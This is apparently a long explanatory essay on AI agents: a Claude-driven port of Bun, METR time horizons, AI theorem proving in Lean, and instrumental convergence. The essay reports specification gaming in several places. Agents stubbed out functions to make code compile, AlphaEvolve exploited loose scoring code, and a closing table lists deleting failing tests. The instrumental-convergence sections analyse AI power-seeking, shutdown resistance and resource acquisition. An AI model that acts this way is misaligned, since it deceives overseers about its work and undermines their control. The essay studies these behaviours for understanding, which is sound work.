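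The wording of a goal caused another problem. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents wrote empty stand-ins for some of the functions that would not compile. They also wrote long comments explaining their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

These reviewers were also copies of Claude. Two of them checked each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They served as a second check for faults that the compiler could not detect. In one case, they found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

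Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, after checking by hand that the tests were really running. The port still broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, the step that registered a file for live reloading was inside a check called an assertion. In Zig the assertion ran in every version of the program, but its Rust replacement runs only in the version that developers use for testing, so the version that users received lacked the step. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig release.

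### Measuring ability by the length of the task

A single project is little evidence of how agents perform in general, so METR uses a measure called the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced in 2025. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the expert, so the horizon is not the time the agent spends working.

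To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. METR then runs an agent six times on each task, checks the results for reward hacking, and fits a logistic curve to them. If t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off, the curve is:

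chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

With a horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a 3-hour task, a 50 percent chance at a 12-hour task and a 20 percent chance at a 48-hour task.

The estimates have grown very quickly, although these come from different versions of METR's task suite:

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
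| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 50 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a work week |

The first three figures come from a review of METR's work on the blog emptysqua.re, and the next two from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the last figure from a report by The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

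The recent values are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) adopted in January take people eight hours or more, and the completion times for many of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

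The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 40 hours could then be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

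However, increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

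### Results on a company's own work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead examines tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents during their work. The agents finished 46 percent of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

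The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs for inference, the software that runs finished models. One plausible reason is that monitoring mainly requires noticing that something has gone wrong, while inference code must be correct and fast within a large existing system.

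In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that figures like these discredit forecasts that extend METR's trend. He compares horizons at 80 percent reliability. Benchmark scores imply a horizon of about 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap exists because the two measures count different things. METR says that its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the code would often be faster. Naam also derives the benchmark horizon from a general index of AI capability, not from direct tests, so the exact ratio isn't very reliable. But only a very large error would remove a gap of this size. OpenAI's agents also seem to succeed about half the time on jobs of two to four hours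 but less than 80 percent of the time on jobs of more than 12 minutes. On the curve above with b equal to 1, the 80 percent horizon would be a quarter of the 50 percent one, or around 45 minutes. So in real work, many short jobs are hard for reasons that have little to do with their length.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Tests check only examples of a program's behaviour, so code can pass them without any cheating and still be wrong. In the calendar most countries use, years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass any test on dates from 1901 to 2099 but give the wrong answer for 2100. The faults that Bun's million checks missed were of this kind.

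Other requirements concern how the code is written rather than what it does. The SWE-bench benchmark takes real problems from open-source projects and uses the projects' tests to score an agent's fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, rejected half of the fixes that passed because of poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. In the online shop, for instance, an agent could correct both copies of the tax calculation and pass every test, but a maintainer might insist on a single shared copy so that the next change can't update one and miss the other.

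Maintainers often ask human contributors for changes too, and an agent could revise its fix after receiving comments. The rejection rate therefore measures how often a fix that passes the tests is unacceptable as first submitted, not how often a supervised agent would fail in the end. Still, SWE-bench scores overstate how much of an agent's work a project could use without changes. The rejections also show a weakness in the training method, because two fixes that pass the same tests get the same advantage, even if one will be harder to maintain.

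## How do AI systems find their way to a proof?

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a test suite checks only examples. For most of history people had to check proofs by reading them, which was slow and laborious. A proof assistant lets a computer check them instead. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

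Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as the main reason to use Lean. Mathlib contains a large body of already checked mathematics that new proofs can build on.

### A proof as a game for one player

In a Lean proof, the state of the game is a list of goals, the statements that remain to be proved. A move is a "tactic", a command that either proves a goal or replaces it with other goals. The player wins when the list is empty.

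Suppose the theorem is that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even number. Three moves prove it:

| Move | Meaning | What remains to be shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | For every n, there is a k with n + n = 2 × k |
| intro n | Let n be any whole number | There is a k with n + n = 2 × k |
| use n | Choose n itself as the k | n + n = 2 × n |
| omega | Run a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic | Nothing |

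The first and last moves are routine, but the second requires a choice. Lean would also have accepted "use n + 1", just as the rules of Go allow losing moves. That would have left the goal n + n = 2 × (n + 1), which is false, so no further moves could have finished the proof.

Once the tactics have built a proof, a small program called the kernel checks all of it. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem past a sound kernel. The kernel may have bugs, though, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to wonder whether an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

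Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels that can recheck a proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that con-leche's checking method cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent.

### How AlphaProof learned to play

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof looks for proofs by combining a neural network with a search, as AlphaZero does. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind reports that the two together performed at silver-medal level.

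A Go program can generate as many practice games as it needs through self-play, but a theorem prover needs a supply of theorems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, started from about one million problems in ordinary language. A version of the language model Gemini translated these into about 80 million formal statements, often with many versions of the same problem. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because the kernel can check a proof of a mistranslated problem just as well. Some of the statements were false, so AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

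AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how good each state is, and a tree search tries the suggestions. AlphaZero's search can list every legal move, but a tactic can contain any formula, so AlphaProof's search samples tactics from the network instead. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a state's value is the estimated number of tactics remaining, written as a negative number. This scoring favors shorter proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, and the value of the whole is the lowest value among them. If one goal seems to be three tactics from completion and another twelve, the value is −12.

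For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated a very large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and simplified versions, and learned from them while continuing to attempt the original. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* calls this method test-time reinforcement learning. It helps when every attempt at the original problem fails, because the network can occasionally solve some of the easier variants, and what it learns from them may help it solve the original.

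The extra training took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours for the whole contest. People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

### Searching in prose and evolving programs

Language models that reason in ordinary prose have produced most of the recent results. They can sketch a plan, guess which known theorem will help, and leave the routine details for later, whereas AlphaProof had to write every step in a form that Lean could check. But nothing checks the prose steps along the way, so one wrong sign can invalidate everything after it.

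The two approaches work well in sequence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. The model searched for proofs in prose and used the formal language to check them. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them.

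Another method suits problems whose answer is an object, such as an arrangement of points or a faster way to do a calculation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs that each construct a candidate object. A scoring program rates the objects, a language model edits the more successful programs, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best earlier general method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2-by-2 tables twice, needed 49 (7 × 7).

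A Lean proof is either complete or not, but AlphaEvolve gets a graded score, so it can build on small improvements. Its result shows that a method with 48 multiplications exists, but showing that no method uses fewer would require a mathematical argument. AlphaEvolve also depends on the quality of the scoring program. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested it on dozens of problems, found it very good at exploiting loose scoring code, for example with degenerate solutions that scored well only because the code allowed small inaccuracies.

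### Very long chains of moves

Some problems are hard mainly because the solution is so long. Ali Shehper, Sergei Gukov and colleagues at Caltech studied this in *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a puzzle from group theory. In its simplest form, the player starts with two words made of the letters x and y and their inverses, and tries to turn them into the words x and y. A letter and its inverse cancel when they are next to each other. A move can invert a word, attach one word to the end of the other, or put a letter at the front of a word and that letter's inverse at the end.

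Three moves turn the words xy and y into the target, x and y. Inverting the second word gives xy and y⁻¹, attaching it to the first gives x and y⁻¹, and inverting it again gives x and y. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture of 1965 holds that a certain class of starting words can always reach the target. Mathematicians have shown that in larger versions of the puzzle, some solvable starting positions need more moves than any computer could make. The words often have to get longer before they can get shorter, so a program that favors moves that shorten them gets stuck. A program that picks moves at random almost never reaches the target.

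Shehper and colleagues bundled useful sequences of moves into "supermoves", so the agent could make several moves with one decision. They solved several families of starting words that had been possible counterexamples to the conjecture for decades. In their comparisons, however, a simple search that always continued from the shortest words it had found so far solved more cases than the agent trained with reinforcement learning.

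### Lemmas and other intermediate objects

The usual equivalent of a supermove in mathematics is a lemma, a smaller result that someone proves because it helps prove a larger one. For example, the proof on Lean's website that there are infinitely many primes first shows that every number above 1 has a prime factor. It then defines the factorial n!, which is 1 × 2 × … × n, and shows that every number from 1 to n divides it.

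For any n, these pieces give a prime larger than n. The number n! + 1 has some prime factor p. If p were n or smaller, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so it would divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p must be larger than n. The factorial, which the theorem doesn't mention, is an instrumental step like AlphaZero's knight sacrifice, and its value becomes clear only at the end.

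A model can also use one of its own theorems as a lemma for another. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the 62-page proof depends on two other new results that OpenAI released with it. Reusing results this way makes long projects possible, but an error in one paper can undermine others that rely on it.

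### The results of 2026

In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the mathematician Daniel Litt said an Olympiad gold medal was a good baseline for what AI could solve at the time. Results in late 2026 went far beyond that. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had written them after attempting about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. A typical result took about three hours of computing at ChatGPT Pro scale, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

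OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a blog about formal mathematics, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. About 45 percent of the 722 papers did. Three withdrawals are too few to measure the difference in reliability between papers with and without Lean code, but a sign error is the sort of mistake that Lean's proof-checking kernel catches.

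djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. One might suspect that the models mostly find counterexamples, which are easier to search for than general proofs. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

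The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in the vertical strip between 0 and 1 lie on its centre line, at 1/2. One of the October papers proved that there are none in the strip beyond 7/8 and so, by symmetry, none below 1/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

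The proof grew out of an argument Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. To put an upper limit on the number of points that satisfy an equation, Stepanov constructed an auxiliary polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each of those points. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts m times, there can be at most D ÷ m points. With a degree of 1,000 and each point counting ten times, the limit is 100. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeats. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that Claude proposed imitating them with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, it proposed a chain of length √X.

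Other projects translated existing human proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, has a proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents directed by the company produced a Lean version in 24 days. The agents found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

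Progress was less impressive on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. If two points on a curve have whole or fractional coordinates, the line through them usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few points can generate infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent points needed to start this process. On y² = x³ − 2, the point x = 3, y = 5 generates all the others, so the rank is 1. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

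A program can easily verify that a curve has high rank by checking that the points given lie on it and are independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* lists the search for such curves among its open problems with automatic verifiers. But finding a better curve doesn't show how high ranks can go, just as AlphaEvolve's finding a method with 48 multiplications doesn't rule out one with 47.

### Do the models form new concepts?

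Litt's essay on AI and mathematics, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, is named after Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. That library holds every proof, along with far more nonsense. Today's models are good at finding proofs, but mathematicians disagree about whether the models also invent concepts that make many later proofs easier, or mostly recombine what people have already invented.

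The elliptic curves support the second view. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's complaint that someone had to reverse-engineer Claude's examples to discover that they used work by Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. Leech and colleagues similarly find little originality in the October paper on the zeta function. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

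Other researchers found the same release more inventive. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding one of his own favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He still calls the solutions "deeply creative", and notes that human mathematicians are also said to apply the same few tricks again and again.

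Sauer's remark is a reason to doubt that recombination shows the models lack creativity. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the November proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses how much Alpöge guided the work over several months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge's account supports part of each view. He says that he steered the project to the right setting, combining two ideas from a simpler case, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

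A good test of a new concept is whether other people can use it, and it's too early to tell for the Riemann proof. Alpöge published no version in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof is 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages, which Marcus gives, a joke. If mathematicians extract a short, general method from the proof, the case that it contains new concepts will be much stronger. Recombining existing ideas was evidently enough to steer toward a known theorem, but it may not be enough where the necessary ideas don't exist yet.

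### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what the person who wrote it intended. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement must also require a, b and c to be positive.

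Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered since antiquity whether an odd number can be perfect. Suppose someone formalises the claim that no odd number above 1 is perfect but forgets to exclude the number itself from the sum. Every number n above 1 is divisible by 1 and n, so the sum is at least n + 1 and cannot equal n. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, but the original question would remain open.

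The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, though a hasty reader could assume it did.

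The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was relatively easy to check because people had already written it in Lean, for the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers used two independent tools to compare this statement with the one Alpöge had proved, and found an exact match. Several kernels then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's files passed, and that one independent kernel took less than half an hour.

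The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check in this way. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena article reports that its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The article argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works. If one of them accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. But a working proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it included groups that don't belong on the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

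Such errors can spread, because later work builds on the same definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to formalise mathematics but warns that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage. Even the informal statement of a problem may need interpretation. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before listing it (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The verifier is stricter than a test suite, but people still have to decide what it should verify.

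Proving is also a very safe kind of steering. A tactic changes only the list of goals, so a failed attempt leaves no damage to repair. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects people who understood the ideas would eventually find some. A theorem also doesn't respond to attempts to prove it, whereas KataGo's adversary learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes. And a proof has to succeed only once because, as djbinder puts it, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven." OpenAI's model made no reported progress on roughly 3,600 of the problems it tried, and those failures used only computing time.

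## Why would a system with one goal seek power or resources?

AlphaGo Zero's influence on the board, the translation guide for Bun and the factorial in the proof about primes were instrumental steps that each helped with one kind of task. Some steps seem to help with almost any task. An agent that has stopped running can't win games, fix bugs or prove theorems, and an agent with more computing power can usually do all three better. The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with many different objectives therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as survival, resources and power.

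### The original argument

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost any advanced AI system would try to protect itself from harm, prevent changes to its objective, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The standard example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) points out that this robot should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that the robot would also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors.

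Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with almost any goal have a reason to file a tax return, since it helps them stay out of trouble, without feeling an urge to do it.

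Bostrom allows for exceptions. The argument that an agent has reason to survive applies only to goals that extend into the future, and an agent may sometimes do better by changing its goals. For example, if nobody will trade with an agent that might break its promises, the agent could gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify the change.

### Shutdown or three other endings

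*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. In a small example of how it works, an agent can either shut down for good or go to a junction, from which it can go to A, B or C and stay there. Each of the four end states (shutdown, A, B and C) has a reward. The agent is very patient, so only the reward of its final state matters.

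Suppose the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state then has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward. The agent should choose shutdown only if the highest reward is there, so the junction is the better choice in three cases out of four. With 1,000 end states beyond the junction, the junction would be better in 1,000 cases out of 1,001.

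Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, which need not be random, and count the ways of assigning them to the states. Four different rewards can go to four end states in 24 ways. Six put the highest reward on shutdown and 18 put it somewhere else. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour staying on. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen but a surviving player can reach thousands of other configurations. Most ways of rewarding these configurations favour survival, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

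In the theorem, a state's power is roughly the average reward an agent could get from there by always acting optimally, taken over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

However, more power doesn't always make an option better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This could happen if a long road led to A, B and C, while a shorter one led only to A and B. The long road offers more power, but it's a detour whenever A or B is best.

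### Which assumptions fail for trained systems

| Assumption | Trained systems |
| --- | --- |
| The agent acts optimally | Rarely true. KataGo beats professionals but loses to amateurs who build rings. |
| Any assignment of rewards to end states is as likely as any other | False. Developers choose rewards for a purpose. |
| The larger set of options contains a matching copy of the smaller one | Depends on the environment, and on how someone divides it into states. |
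| The agent sees the complete state | True in Go. A coding agent sees only the files and outputs it has requested. |
| The agent gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present | Varies. Many systems train on tasks that end after minutes or hours. |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, but they still expect their main conclusions to extend to trained systems, because the field is trying to bring those systems closer to optimal play. The agent's patience matters a lot in the example. An agent that cared only about its next state would compare the junction's own reward with the reward for shutdown, and each would be higher half the time.

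The assumption about rewards is the most problematic. Suppose A is a program that passes its tests, and the developer gives A a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The junction is then always the better choice, rather than three times in four. If the developer instead rewards only shutting down on request, the junction is never better. The count is a way of reasoning about an agent whose objective is unknown, so anyone who knows the objective should use that instead.

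### Being useful and being worth pursuing

Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, but few people try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses this point to distinguish whether something is useful to have from whether it is wise to pursue. If an AI system's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

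Gallow then finds that a perfectly rational agent with random desires would tend to favour acts with more predictable results, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that leave it more choices later. The bias toward keeping desires can be worked out like the four-state example. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if each result is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times in three.

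None of these biases is toward survival itself. Gallow imagines an agent choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if the agent survives. An agent with random desires will usually prefer roulette, because it can lead to many more choices. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best, and that learning what future systems will want requires empirical work.

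The best answer to Gallow is that a bias can be very large. In another of his examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are 100 prizes and the agent's desires are random, it will take the first only if that is its favourite, so there is a 99% chance that it will turn the first prize down. The roulette result also depends on a safe option that leaves the agent alive with nothing more to decide, whereas staying alive normally keeps choices open. Gallow's distinction still refutes the claim that an agent will seek power whatever it wants, but the strength of any bias toward survival or resources depends on the situation.

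An agent may have less reason to keep its goals than Gallow's calculation suggests. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Comparing one kind of power with another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If one option offers everything a second option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Surviving usually offers nearly everything that not surviving does, and more, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly what would have happened without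 it.

But most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two abilities. A "veto" lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others:

| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
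| --- | --- | --- |
| To avoid one particular outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent's goals determine which abilities give it more useful power. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict their choices.

Developers usually know something, though, and even a little knowledge can settle such a comparison. A coding agent that scores only when every test passes is close to the second row, so it should favour the boost. Tarsney also shows that the problem shrinks for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources, he thinks the thesis may predict little. So the thesis is strongest where an AI system could already come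 close to overpowering everyone else. The section "Could such steering let an AI system overpower people?" examines that possibility.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each person has the power to get any pizza they like. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

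### Helping the goal, pursuing it, and pursuing it to catastrophe

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence for the first claim isn't enough to establish the others, because agents can care about several things. For example, Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught.

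Thorstad also objects to the counting of states in Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose a developer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 end states and the junction still has three, an agent with randomly chosen rewards will prefer Dreamland 100 times in 103. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as another form of shutdown, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

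This seems to rule out treating "three in four" as a forecast for real systems. The best reply is an argument that doesn't depend on the count, such as Omohundro's about the chess robot. If the robot is rewarded only for chess, being shut down and counting sheep are both worth nothing to it, so it should avoid both. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal is.

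That reply works best for an agent that has no other goal. Thorstad doubts that language models are like this. GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research, even when told to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) goes further and argues that language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, because they get their goals from users' prompts.

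A goal that comes from outside a system can still require instrumental steps. AlphaGo Zero had no drive to build influence on the board, but learned to do so because it helped it win. GPT-4o's refusal is some evidence that models learn to weigh other values, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than what an agent does when a forbidden shortcut would work. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional and looks for signs of instrumental behaviour at successive stages of a model's training. The section "Have AI systems taken means that nobody asked for?" covers what agents have done.

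### What counts as power on a board, in a proof and in code

In Go, a powerful position is one from which many continuations win. Influence makes a position more powerful, and so does keeping a group of stones alive, since a captured group can do nothing more. A program pursues these advantages only as far as they help it win, so when it is ahead it may give up territory for a safer win.

Thorstad's first claim is true even of a Go program, since more computing power would help AlphaGo Zero win. His second claim is not true of AlphaGo Zero, which observes only the game and has 362 moves, none of which can buy a processor or protect its power supply. Its search follows the rules of Go, so it never examines a line of play in which someone turns off the machine, and no training game rewarded it for preventing that. Even if it played perfectly, it would only make good moves on the board. Omohundro's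 chess robot could have the same goal as an ordinary chess program. It would resist shutdown only because Omohundro imagines that it can also recognise the off switch and stop people from using it.

For AlphaProof, power consists of lemmas and assumptions that make many goals easier to prove. Extra computing time would help, but it has no tactic for requesting it. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's story of an AI system that, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the planet into computers. A prover that can only apply Lean tactics couldn't start on this plan, but one with the same objective that can also run commands on a computer could at least look for more machines.

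A coding agent's options depend on its permissions. Suppose that its only objective is to make the online shop's tests pass:

| What the agent can do | Steps that could help |
| --- | --- |
| Edit the shop's code | Find the fault, correct it, keep notes for later |
| Edit the tests as well | Delete a test that fails |
| Start other machines as well | Make many attempts at once |
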